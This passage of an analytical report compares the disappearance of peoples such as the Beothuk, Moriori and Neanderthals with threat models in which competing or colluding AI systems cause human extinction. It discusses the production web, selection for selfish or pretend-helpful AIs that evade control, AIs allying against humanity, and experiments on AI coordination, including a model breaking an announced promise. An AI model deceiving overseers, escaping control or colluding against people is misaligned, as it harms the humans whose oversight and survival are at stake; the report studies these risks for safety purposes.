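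Other Aboriginal Tasmanians outlived Truganini, who died in 1876 and whom many people called the last. A museum displayed her skeleton against her wishes. Large families descended from Aboriginal women and sealers lived on the islands of Bass Strait. For much of the twentieth century, officials told Aboriginal Tasmanians that they did not exist. Estimates of the number of people who identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians today run from 6,000 to more than 23,000.

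A New Zealand court awarded nearly all of the Chatham Islands to Ngāti Mutunga in 1870, on the ground that they had conquered the islands. Schools then taught generations of children that the Moriori had died out, but about 1,800 people identified as Moriori in 2023.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the most famous people to have disappeared after others arrived. They had lived in Europe for several hundred thousand years when *Homo sapiens* spread across it, and they were gone by about 40,000 years ago. They may have survived a few thousand years longer in southern Spain, if the disputed late dates there are right. If the newcomers caused the disappearance, they did so as separate bands, and no one supposes they had a plan for the whole continent.

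In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues tested whether climate could have caused the extinction. They combined data from well-dated sites in three periods between about 43,000 and 36,500 years ago with simulations of the climate in each period. They then used a computer program to work out what conditions each population had lived in and where else in Europe those conditions existed.

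In the last period studied, Neanderthals lived only near the Mediterranean, even though the climate had become milder and the conditions they had lived in before covered a much larger area. Modern humans were expanding at the same time. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition with modern humans had kept Neanderthals out of land that still suited them.

This is an argument by elimination, and it rests on few sites. Only five Neanderthal sites represent the last period. The model placed three or four of them in suitable country, depending on how strictly "suitable" is defined, and chance could explain that result. Ruling out climate also doesn't show that competition was the cause.

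A later simulation by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann (2020) supports the same conclusion. It modelled Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across Eurasia, eating, competing and interbreeding as the climate changed. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at about the time the real ones did only if modern humans were considerably better at getting food. Abrupt changes in climate made little difference.

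*Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (2023) found that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for longer where there were more small and medium-sized plant-eaters to hunt, as one would expect if the two groups competed for food. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) found that Neanderthals lasted longest in southern Spain and Portugal, which modern humans had not yet settled.

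But Neanderthals may not have needed a competitor to die out. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) uses two models of populations that were already small before modern humans came. In these models, inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck put Neanderthals at considerable risk of extinction, even if they were as capable as modern humans and never met any.

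These explanations can be combined. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP and Neanderthal territorial habitability* (2025) finds that the area fit for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their numbers fell, and suggests that scattered groups had lost touch with one another. Modern humans living between these groups could have isolated them without fighting anyone or eating all the game. The timing is also hard to explain by chance, since Neanderthals had survived many earlier swings in climate but disappeared within a few thousand years of the newcomers' arrival.

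Neanderthals also left descendants. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals joined the newcomers' families. By the strict definition, modern humans partly absorbed them.

### Peoples who survived

These cases are all famous because a people disappeared or nearly did, so relying on them makes such outcomes look more common than they were. According to Adhikari, the Beothuk are the only Indigenous people in Canada whose extinction Canadians acknowledge. Their neighbours, the Mi'kmaq and the Innu, met the same European empires and still exist.

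Pastore attributes the difference to trade. Elsewhere in North America, Native people trapped furs to trade for metal tools, so traders had a reason to keep them alive. In Newfoundland, European fishermen left their huts and drying racks empty every winter, and the Beothuk could take the nails, which they worked into weapon points. They had little need to trade, so settlers trapped the furs themselves. The Beothuk then had no trader, missionary or government agent to protect them from the people who wanted their salmon.

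Rivalry between the empires helped some of the Beothuk's neighbours. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Post-Contact Beothuk History* notes that Britain and France usually tried to win Native allies in their wars. The Mi'kmaq got guns from the French, but the Beothuk had none and would have been of little use in a war that navies decided. Competition among powerful groups therefore protected weaker peoples when the powerful wanted them as allies, but not when the competition was for the weaker peoples' food.

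The contact that brought the Mi'kmaq such help also exposed them to epidemics, wars that others had started and missionaries who attacked their beliefs. It is also unclear how free the Beothuk were to choose trade. Adhikari points out that early visitors had robbed them, shot at them and probably kidnapped some of them, so they had good reason to stay away.

Geography also affected whether a people survived. The Beothuk, the Tasmanians and the Moriori all lived on islands, where newcomers could reach every good stretch of coast and the islanders had few other places to go. In California, some Native people survived in the mountains, on reservations or as ranch workers. The United States now recognises 109 tribes there.

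The historical record is also biased in the other direction. Historians know about the Beothuk because a few officials wrote reports and Shanawdithit lived long enough to describe her people. A band of 50 that starved before anyone wrote down its name would not appear in any list of lost peoples, so nobody knows how many such bands there were.

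## How competing AI systems could cause human extinction

No AI system has yet taken a people's land or food, so the argument that competing AI systems could cause human extinction relies on scenarios and mathematical models. In the best-known scenario, AIs run ordinary companies without planning to harm anyone.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario he calls the production web. Technology firms start selling software that can manage staff and negotiate deals. Companies that use it outcompete those that don't, until highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another. Software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who retire on generous terms.

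People benefit at first, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to prove harm in court, and regulators cannot trace deals that the companies settle in digital currencies. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then have less and less reason to serve people. They gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

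Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off rejoins the others. In the production web, the pressure to produce more keeps the process going whether software replaces managers or engineers first. If governments demand detailed reports, companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. Shutting down one company would leave its business to a rival.

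The herding families are in a similar position, since the grass disappears no matter which family adds the last cow. The companies have no plan to harm people and no agreement to restrain themselves, but they do trade with one another, which requires peace and some way to enforce contracts.

In a faster version of the story, three organisations run entirely by software build factories that build more factories. They divide the Earth into three sectors to avoid a war, but each expands as fast as it can in case war comes anyway. Each factory leads to five more every day. If each covered a hectare and none shut down, a single factory would become enough factories to cover most of the Earth's land in 13 days. Energy and raw materials would run short long before that, but such growth could still leave people without a refuge, even if no factory was built to hunt them.

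Critch also imagines two countries that let software respond to any attack with annihilation, so that one false alarm kills everyone. Estimates of how much food would remain after a nuclear war suggest that many people would survive, so this scenario would require deadlier weapons than today's.

The production web is more convincing about how people would lose control than about how they would die. Critch does not explain what would use up the oxygen, or how much of the Earth the companies would need. A later review of his post also objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

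### Whether loyal AIs would let their owners starve

In comments on the post, Christiano argued that the story works only if the individual AIs are already failing to serve their owners' interests. Shareholders want to eat and breathe, so an AI chief executive that served them would have no reason to maximise production for its own sake. It would warn the board about where competition was leading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

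Critch replied that the board might have told the AI to stop asking. Meetings with humans slow a company down, so each board lets its AI make more decisions alone to keep up with the others. The AI may even warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but they fail to agree, which makes this a tragedy of the commons with human supervision as the shared resource.

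Christiano also thought that the cost of looking after people was too small to matter in competition. If the average investor reinvests 99% of its income and another reinvests only 95%, the second investor's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the amount reinvested, that share falls by only about 31%. In either case, the second investor ends up thousands of times richer. Christiano thought competition was more likely to cause harm through war or insecure property.

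Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ruthless companies might gain a decisive lead early on and that others would then copy or invest in them. Christiano asked why a company that cared only about power would beat one that cared about people but invested just as much. Critch never gave an example that Christiano found convincing.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted that governments would let the race continue. A few large powers control most of the world's economy and weapons, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would know about the danger and could force companies to slow down. Critch still personally estimated a 10% or greater chance that a race between rival cultures would cause extinction this century, compared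 with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

The dispute therefore depends on whether AIs remain loyal to anyone. If they do, competition could cause extinction only by overriding the wishes of owners, voters and governments, all of whom want to live. The production web could cause extinction with far fewer human mistakes if the AIs were loyal to no one.

### Selection for selfish systems

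Competition itself might produce AIs that are loyal to no one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits help them spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and run more copies of those that do well.

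Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the AI wants to survive. If companies and armies keep whichever systems gain the most money or power, systems that deceive people or evade rules may spread because these methods work. Hendrycks also doubts that the evolutionary pressures usually used to explain kindness would protect people. Animals often help relatives or partners who can return the favour, but AIs would have more in common with one another than with humans and might gain little from human help.

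Small differences in growth compound quickly when generations are short. Suppose one kind of AI doubles in number with each new version, while another spends a twentieth of its income on people and so grows 1.9-fold. If they start in equal numbers, the first kind will outnumber the second by about 13 to 1 after 50 versions.

But the kinder AIs in this example are still multiplying. Their share of the population is shrinking even though, unlike the losing algae in the tank, they aren't running out of anything. Selection for selfish AIs would harm people only if those AIs took or ruined something people needed.

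### From lost influence to extinction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose their influence without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore voters, and may then relax the rules that protected them from the companies.

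Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Under this report's definitions, that loss would be disempowerment, which people could survive, as the Plains nations survived the loss of the bison.

Disempowerment would remove many of the protections in the fourth premise, because people who had lost their influence could not rely on law, ownership or being needed. Whether they starved would still depend on how much the AIs took. People with no property or benefits would die if wages fell below subsistence, but billions of powerless people could survive if the AIs stopped growing once they used half the Earth's farmland.

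### A model of AIs that need people

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to work out when this would be true.

They divide AI into lineages, whose members share computing infrastructure and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each member, called an instance, is a fixed amount of computing power. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either helps people or spends all its income on making more instances. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's instances that help people.

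In a normal cycle, an unhelpful instance leaves *m* instances for the next cycle. A helpful one gives up a fraction *c* of its income and leaves *m*(1 − *c*). If every cycle were normal, lineages that never helped would take over, even though helping made humanity richer, because every lineage would benefit from a richer humanity whether or not it had helped.

However, instances in the same lineage can fail together, with probability *p* in each cycle, for example because of a fault in their shared weights or a power cut. A lineage can repair some of the damage itself, which leaves *A* instances for each one it had. People can also repair instances, and each one they repair adds *H* more. They repair a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their repairs.

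| | Left after a normal cycle | Left after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | *m*(1 − *c*) | *A* + *sH* |
| Unhelpful instance | *m* | *A* + (1 − *s*)*H* |

The lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

*p* log(*A* + *sfH* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)*H*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*)).

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. A lineage that grows for a hundred cycles and then loses every instance is extinct, whatever its average growth was. Helping people therefore works like insurance, because it slightly reduces a lineage's growth in most cycles but prevents its extinction in a few.

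### When selection favours helping

The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one in which the share of helpful instances is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one. Selection favours some help only if people direct their repairs accurately enough:

*s* > [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *A*/*H*)] / [2*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

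The same condition also sets a limit on how well a lineage can repair itself:

*A*/*H* < (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

Lo and Zhao give an example in which 2% of cycles bring a shared failure and helping costs 10% of income. These are the shares of helpful instances that selection would favour:

| Accuracy of human repair, *s* | Self-repair relative to human repair, *A*/*H* | Share that helps |
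|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10.2% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Even AIs that depend entirely on perfectly accurate human repair help people only a fifth of the time. AIs stop helping altogether once they can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can, so being needed stops protecting people long before AIs can manage without them.

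The model assumes that instances in a lineage choose independently, so some can help while others multiply. But copies of one AI model may all act alike, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full help or none. By their formula, with the same costs and perfectly accurate repair, selection favours full help only if self-repair is below about 0.6% of human repair.

A lineage could also spend income to improve its own ability to recover. Suppose people direct their repairs with 95% accuracy, each repair adds one instance, and helping takes 10% of income. Each unit of income spent on helping then brings nine units of repair after a failure. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine units, the fastest-growing lineage completely stops helping people.

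People can do better by also rewarding helpful AIs in normal times, with money or computing power. If they make no mistakes about which AIs to reward, and the reward is at least as large as what an AI gives up by helping, selection favours lineages that always help. This is true even if AIs can repair themselves, but only while people have something to give.

### What happens to human numbers

To find out whether people survive, Lo and Zhao need a second equation, for the growth of the human population. They set its growth rate per human generation at

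*g* + *E*(*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*).

Here *g* is the rate at which people would multiply without AI, *b* is the benefit of helpful AI activity and *d* is the harm from the rest. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of instances per person and may level off at some maximum. If AIs can outgrow people without human repair, people survive in the long run when the share of helpful instances is above

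(*d* − *g*/*E*ₘₐₓ)/(*b* + *d*),

and their numbers fall to zero when it is below.

For example, if *g* is 0.1, *b* is 0.4, *d* is 0.2 and the maximum exposure is 5, at least 30% of AI instances must help to keep human numbers from eventually falling. If only 10% help, human numbers eventually fall by about 45% a generation.

Every result in the paper about human survival depends on this equation or a close variant, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from land, food or energy. The conditions under which selection favours some help do not depend on it. Lo and Zhao also assume the first premise, because in their equation unhelpful AIs harm people and more of them do more harm. If the maximum exposure in the example were 0.4 instead of 5, people would survive even if no AI helped them, because the harm could never exceed their natural growth.

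Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough help for human survival in only 2.4% of them, but this rose to 36.4% when people gave a reward worth 20% of an instance's income. This suggests that paying for help could make a large difference, but the percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values.

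### How help can disappear

Growth in the number of AIs can alone be enough to make them stop helping people. Suppose people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, which all AIs share. In the example with a 2% failure rate, a 10% cost and perfect accuracy, about 18% of instances help if self-repair starts at 2% of human repair. If the AI population then grows tenfold, each instance can expect a tenth as much human repair, and the share that helps falls to 0.4%. With slightly more growth, it reaches zero.

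Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers fall to zero if people need at least some help to survive and AIs can also outgrow them without human repair. This happens because there are too many AIs for human help to matter to any of them, even though no AI becomes more hostile or better at repairing itself. If the number of AIs would shrink without human repair, it cannot grow forever, and the incentive to help may return after a run of failures.

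AIs can also stop helping because people stop checking which AIs are helpful. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from it. Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If those who don't check share fully in the benefits, they have more descendants, and eventually nobody checks. AIs then have no reason to help. In the 2% and 10% example, selection favours AIs that don't help at all unless at least 71% of people check, even if those people never make a mistake.

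Here too, the human population falls to zero if people need some help and AIs can outgrow them without help. Lo and Zhao add that this could happen while AIs still depended on humans for technology. But the proof requires that AIs can recover from failures to some extent on their own, since otherwise they could not keep growing without human repair.

This argument from free riding seems weaker than the one from growing numbers. A government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, so people don't have to rely on volunteers or inherited habits. But inspectors cannot solve the problem of growing numbers if there are too few resources to reward the AIs they approve.

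### A race that luck can decide

When the number of AIs that humans can repair depends on the size of the human population, a change in that population can reinforce itself. If the population falls, people can repair fewer AIs, so AIs have less reason to help them, and the population falls further. Growth can reinforce itself in the same way.

Lo and Zhao simulate this with shared failures in 10% of cycles, a 20% cost of helping, 98% accuracy and *A* = 0.5. They let *H* equal the human population, measured in arbitrary units. Without any human repair, the AIs would still grow by about 3.3% per cycle in the long run. People need 32% of instances to help. The formula for the favoured share gives:

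| Human population | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 32.5% |
| 5 | 39% |

People are safe once their population passes about 2.9, because help then keeps it growing. Below that level, the population may still grow if AIs are rare, but to survive, people have to reach 2.9 before the AIs become too numerous.

Two simulations with the same starting point ended in opposite ways. In one, five shared failures during the first human generation kept the AIs' numbers down, and by the fourth generation the human population was large enough to survive. In the other, the AIs suffered only one failure and multiplied faster. The harm they did outweighed human growth before the population was large enough, and human numbers fell towards zero. Across 1,000 simulations, the human population became large enough to survive within ten generations 52% of the time.

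### AIs that cannot repair themselves

The outcome is different if AIs depend completely on people. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers do not settle at zero if an AI lineage cannot repair itself, human repair fades away as people become fewer, and exposure to AI has a maximum. As people die, shared failures destroy more of the AI population, so the harm falls and people can recover.

In a simulation of this case, people direct repairs with 80% accuracy, and selection favours having 20% of instances help. People need 32% to help, so the human population shrinks. The AI population then collapses, people recover, and the AIs start to multiply again.

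Butler was therefore partly right, but this protection does not depend on kindness. The AIs keep harming people until they have damaged their own means of recovery.

AI systems' dependence on people may protect people less than the mathematics suggests. The model allows a human population to shrink to a tiny fraction of one person and then grow back, which a real population cannot do. In Gause's experiments, the predator *Didinium* ate all of its prey even though it depended on them completely. Dependence would save people only if the AI population crashed while enough people were left to rebuild. That would depend on how soon the next failure came and how fast the harm grew.

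### Whether AIs are selected for survival

The biological models may not accurately describe how AIs spread. Developers choose which systems to copy, and customers pay for useful ones, much as farmers breed dairy cows for milk. Many generations of this breeding have not made cows good at escaping from farms. A system that resists shutdown or wastes its owner's money is a bad product, even if it tries hard to survive.

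This objection is strongest while people are the customers. In Critch's story, automated companies sell mostly to other automated companies, so systems spread by being useful to machines. Even a system that serves its human owner well may harm everyone else, as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

People may also reward systems that only appear useful. Another part of Lo and Zhao's paper models people who can restrict the copying of AIs they judge unhelpful. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. People misjudge one AI in ten. If the penalty for seeming unhelpful is below about 12% of an AI's growth, selection favours open selfishness. If it is above about 56%, selection favours pretence, because people sometimes penalise honest AIs by mistake but never penalise pretenders. Selection favours genuine help only between these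 two thresholds, a range that better judgement would widen.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. In simulations where people first favoured helpful AIs and then removed their controls, the AI population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, depending on the costs and risks, to approach the level of help that selection favoured. If a cycle lasts six months, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Developers can change how they train a model in a single cycle, so their choices could easily matter more than natural selection while they remain in charge.

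### Whether people could change the rules

People own the companies that build AI, and their governments can tax, restrict or close those companies. People thus start with protections that most of the weak agents in earlier examples, including bison, never had. The Beothuk, for example, did not own the salmon merchants' boats. Giving AIs property rights might preserve some of these protections if humans and AIs came to rely on the same courts.

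People have to keep the ability to do without AI, which is difficult. An order to shut down a system is of little use if hospitals and power stations cannot run without it.

In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao model how independent of AI people remain. Staying independent reduces a person's growth by some fraction in normal times but protects them when AI fails. The share of independence that selection favours is the chance of a failure in a generation divided by that fraction, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose independence reduces growth by 30%, and people need to be at least 40% independent to control AI. With 50 AI cycles in a human generation, a failure rate of 1% per cycle is enough to keep everyone independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the rate falls to 0.2%, independence falls to about 32%, which is too low for people to control it.

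As with free riding, a government could act sooner than natural selection. Armies keep backup equipment that they rarely use, and a law could require hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI. Such rules would be expensive, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals, as in Critch's story. But extinction would be far worse, so governments have a strong reason to agree on such rules if they see the danger in time.

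### Whether many AIs leave room for correction

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that a multipolar world, with many powerful AIs, allows mistakes in an AI's goals to be corrected. If one AI ruled everything and had the wrong goals, nobody else would be strong enough to correct it. With many AIs, some might oppose the others or protect people from them.

In the example of the plain, the ten families left the foragers only half the food they needed, but if one family had given them its 9.5 units, they would have had more than enough. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of caring enough about people to do the same. If these chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one AI will care enough, compared with 10% if a single AI rules.

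Having several powerful AIs makes it more likely that at least one cares about human survival, but two things could remove this advantage. AIs trained in similar ways may all care or all be indifferent, in which case having more of them would not make it more likely that one cares. An AI that does care must also be strong enough to hold its share of resources against the others. Its rivals will take any land and water that it leaves for people but does not defend.

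## Whether AI systems would in fact fail to cooperate

Scenarios of competing AIs assume that the AIs cooperate only partly or not at all, but many of the people who worry most about AI expect AIs to cooperate with one another.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2022 whether AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity. He supposed that training such an AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to more than 5% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought that this many copies could win, but he assumed that they would work together against humanity. If they did, he thought humanity would be little safer for having many companies and governments with their own AIs, because only the total strength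 of each side would matter.

Some readers disputed this premise. One argued that if AIs pursue their goals to the extreme, even a small difference between two AIs' goals might end their cooperation. Another thought the scenario required a central body that tracked events and sent plans to every copy, and wanted Karnofsky's side to say so openly. A critic in a related debate expected AIs to coordinate better than people do, but doubted that all of them would unite against all humans, since AIs could grow rich lawfully and people would be no threat to them.

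One reply was that nobody knows whether AIs would share goals or find it easier to work with one another than with people, but that both are fairly likely if developers build them in similar ways. Karnofsky had also set motives aside and asked only whether a united attack could succeed. The critics showed that his argument leaves out AIs that fail to unite, but this does not refute it. Such AIs might still starve people by taking land and energy separately.

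### How rival AIs might reach an agreement

Cooperation is easiest between copies of one AI, which share weights and so may share goals. Peace between them could help them grow, as peace between nests may help some invasive ants. But shared weights do not guarantee shared goals. Two copies that work for rival companies, for example, may each try to help their own company win.

AIs from different developers would need another basis for trust. Suppose two AIs make a deal. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes several bases for trust, including the ability to read one another's code.

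Now suppose each AI can read the other's program before acting, and both run a program that keeps the deal only with an exact copy of itself. Both keep the deal and get 3. If one AI rewrote its program to cheat, the programs would no longer match, so the other would break the deal too, and the cheater would get 1 instead of 3. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that AIs that can reason about one another's code would probably behave like a single agent.

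AIs could also build an enforcer. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent AIs would learn to state their goals exactly. They could then build a new AI whose goal was a weighted sum of theirs and give it all their resources. In the earlier bargaining example, war left each side with an expected 0.4 of a pot worth 1. A joint successor that weighted both goals equally would avoid the war and give each side 0.5. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has also suggested that AIs with different goals might merge.

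People would have trouble joining such a deal because they could not check whether the new AI had their values. The AIs could help them check, but each extra party would leave less for the others.

Ruthenis also argues that AIs might not need to communicate, because the better two agents reason, the more alike their reasoning becomes, and each can predict the other by examining its own thoughts. If an AI concludes that it should join a conspiracy, it can expect the others to conclude the same. This argument seems more convincing about whether AIs would make a deal than about how they would divide the gains. An AI with ten data centres and an AI with a thousand may reason equally well and still want different shares.

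Ruthenis's simplest argument is about speed. Suppose two colonial powers that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory, and the tribe offers to help one of them against the other. That power's diplomats meet the rival's diplomats many times before they next meet the tribe. They discuss the offer, and the rival makes a better one. The tribe loses because it cannot respond in time. AIs that could exchange thousands of messages while a person read one would have the same advantage.

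A commenter replied that AIs partly loyal to people would ally around human interests and the rest would form an opposing alliance, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Humans would then have strong allies, but only if some of the strong AIs were at least partly loyal to people.

### What could prevent agreement

The obstacles to a bargain between humans and AIs could also arise between AIs. Each may overestimate its chance of winning a war, and each may be unable to promise credibly that it will not use its strength later. Rapid progress makes promises harder to trust, because a developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may not honour the old one's deals.

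AI systems would be much less uncertain about whether others will keep their promises if they could read each other's code. But today's AI models are networks of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers whether a model will keep a promise. An AI could also show its partner one program and run another.

Inspection would not have to be perfect, however. In the example above, suppose a cheat passes as honest with probability *q*, and honest AIs always recognise each other. A cheat can then expect

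5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*,

which is more than the honest payoff of 3 only if *q* is above one half. Inspectors who caught most cheats would be good enough. If a cheat stood to gain 50 instead of 5, they would have to catch about 96% of them.

Current models do not treat their own promises as binding. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put them in a fishing game in which they announced their catches in advance. In one three-player game, the lake was safe if the total catch was nine or less. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish and then caught five, reasoning that the total would still be safe. Another announced two and caught none, because it did not trust the others to keep their combined catch to seven. Neither broken promise harmed the lake, but AIs that could not rely on one another's announcements would find it hard to agree on a limit.

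### Copies that choose the same thing

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways groups of AIs can cause harm, citing a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In conflict, AIs with opposed aims work against one another. In miscoordination, AIs fail to reach an outcome that would suit them all. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that harm others. Karnofsky's premise is about collusion, but most experiments so far have tested miscoordination.

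Agents can fail to coordinate because they reason similarly. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model collect eight balls without communicating. In one version, a copy got a ball only if the other did not choose the same ball at the same moment. When the experimenters turned off the randomness in the model's choices, the copies never finished. They chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one copy the leader and the other the follower did not help.

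If *N* copies choose independently among *K* targets, using the same probabilities, they can all choose the same target every time. But the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If copies of an AI system each pick one of eight targets independently and at random, the chance that they all pick different targets is 87.5% for two copies, 41% for four and 0.24% for eight. Copies that are perfect at acting together can therefore still be very bad at dividing up work.

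Asking each copy to predict the other did not solve the problem. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both copies had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues then told each copy to work out how to divide the task based on the scene they could both see, and to take the part that matched its role. Across all versions of the task, the success rate rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with this instruction.

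In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found similar crowding when AIs shared two computer servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew how server A, which had failed, might recover and saw proof that it was working again, all nine chose it in every trial, so they completed only six jobs and left B idle. Any one of them could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by choosing B.

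All five models in the study left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what to do with it, spread out the requests of two of the models.

Adding agents to a group can also reduce its efficiency when the agents give up nothing by working together. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), efficiency fell as groups grew, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro agents and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini agents. Most groups still finished more tasks in total.

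These failures give people little protection. Giving each AI a role, or for some models just a number, may be enough for them to split up the work, and an AI that wanted to coordinate could assign the roles or numbers itself.

### When more capable agents share worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), the physicist Neil Johnson tested whether more sophisticated groups of agents are better at sharing a scarce resource. He used seven agents, each built on a small language model. In every round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back. The resource had a capacity of between one and six agents. If the number that tried was within capacity, those that tried scored a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

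In the simplest group, each agent tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents in more sophisticated groups used different language models to forecast demand, learned from their scores, or sensed which other agents behaved like them. The simplest group overloaded the resource least when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, while the most sophisticated groups overloaded it least when it could serve more.

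| Agents the resource can serve | Overloads with random choice | Overloads with diverse models, learning and sensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 26% | 91.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 36% | Close to zero |

The random figures follow from the simple agents' rule. The reversal happened because the sophisticated agents tended to split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Either group was enough to overload a resource that could serve only two agents, but not one that could serve four. When the resource was scarce, agents that sensed one another overloaded it less than similar agents that only learned, because sensing kept the groups small.

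Johnson concludes that some agents profit while the group fails. When the resource could serve only one agent, agents that followed their models' forecasts scored points in 84% of rounds. But the resource worked in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine-tenths of those points came from holding back. These agents predicted overload well but seldom got the resource.

The comparison also favours the simple group because its designer set its rate of attempts to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know. "Sophistication" here means variety, learning and sensing, and none of the models was large.

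*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared large models with small ones. When four agents shared two places, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips. But the groups also differed in other ways, such as their assigned personalities, which had a large effect. When three agents shared one place, groups of optimists overloaded it 89% of the time and groups of cautious agents only 25%. It is therefore uncertain whether greater ability caused the larger models' worse result.

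### Whether AIs preserve a common stock

A fishery or a forest is a harder test of cooperation than a resource with a fixed number of places, because taking too much now leaves less for later. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared such a resource, and most groups failed to preserve it.

Newer models can also fail. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models and found that some could calculate sustainable catches almost perfectly but still did not make the resource last. GPT-4o and o3 did well at both.

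Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how scarcity changes the result. Four copies of one model each had to keep their own household supplied with electricity at night. They could draw on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when it was half full, but they could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when the households' demand was no greater than its fastest rate of renewal, and overdrew it when demand was greater. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, on average over 24 rounds.

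| | Demand 10% above fastest renewal | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 39.4% |
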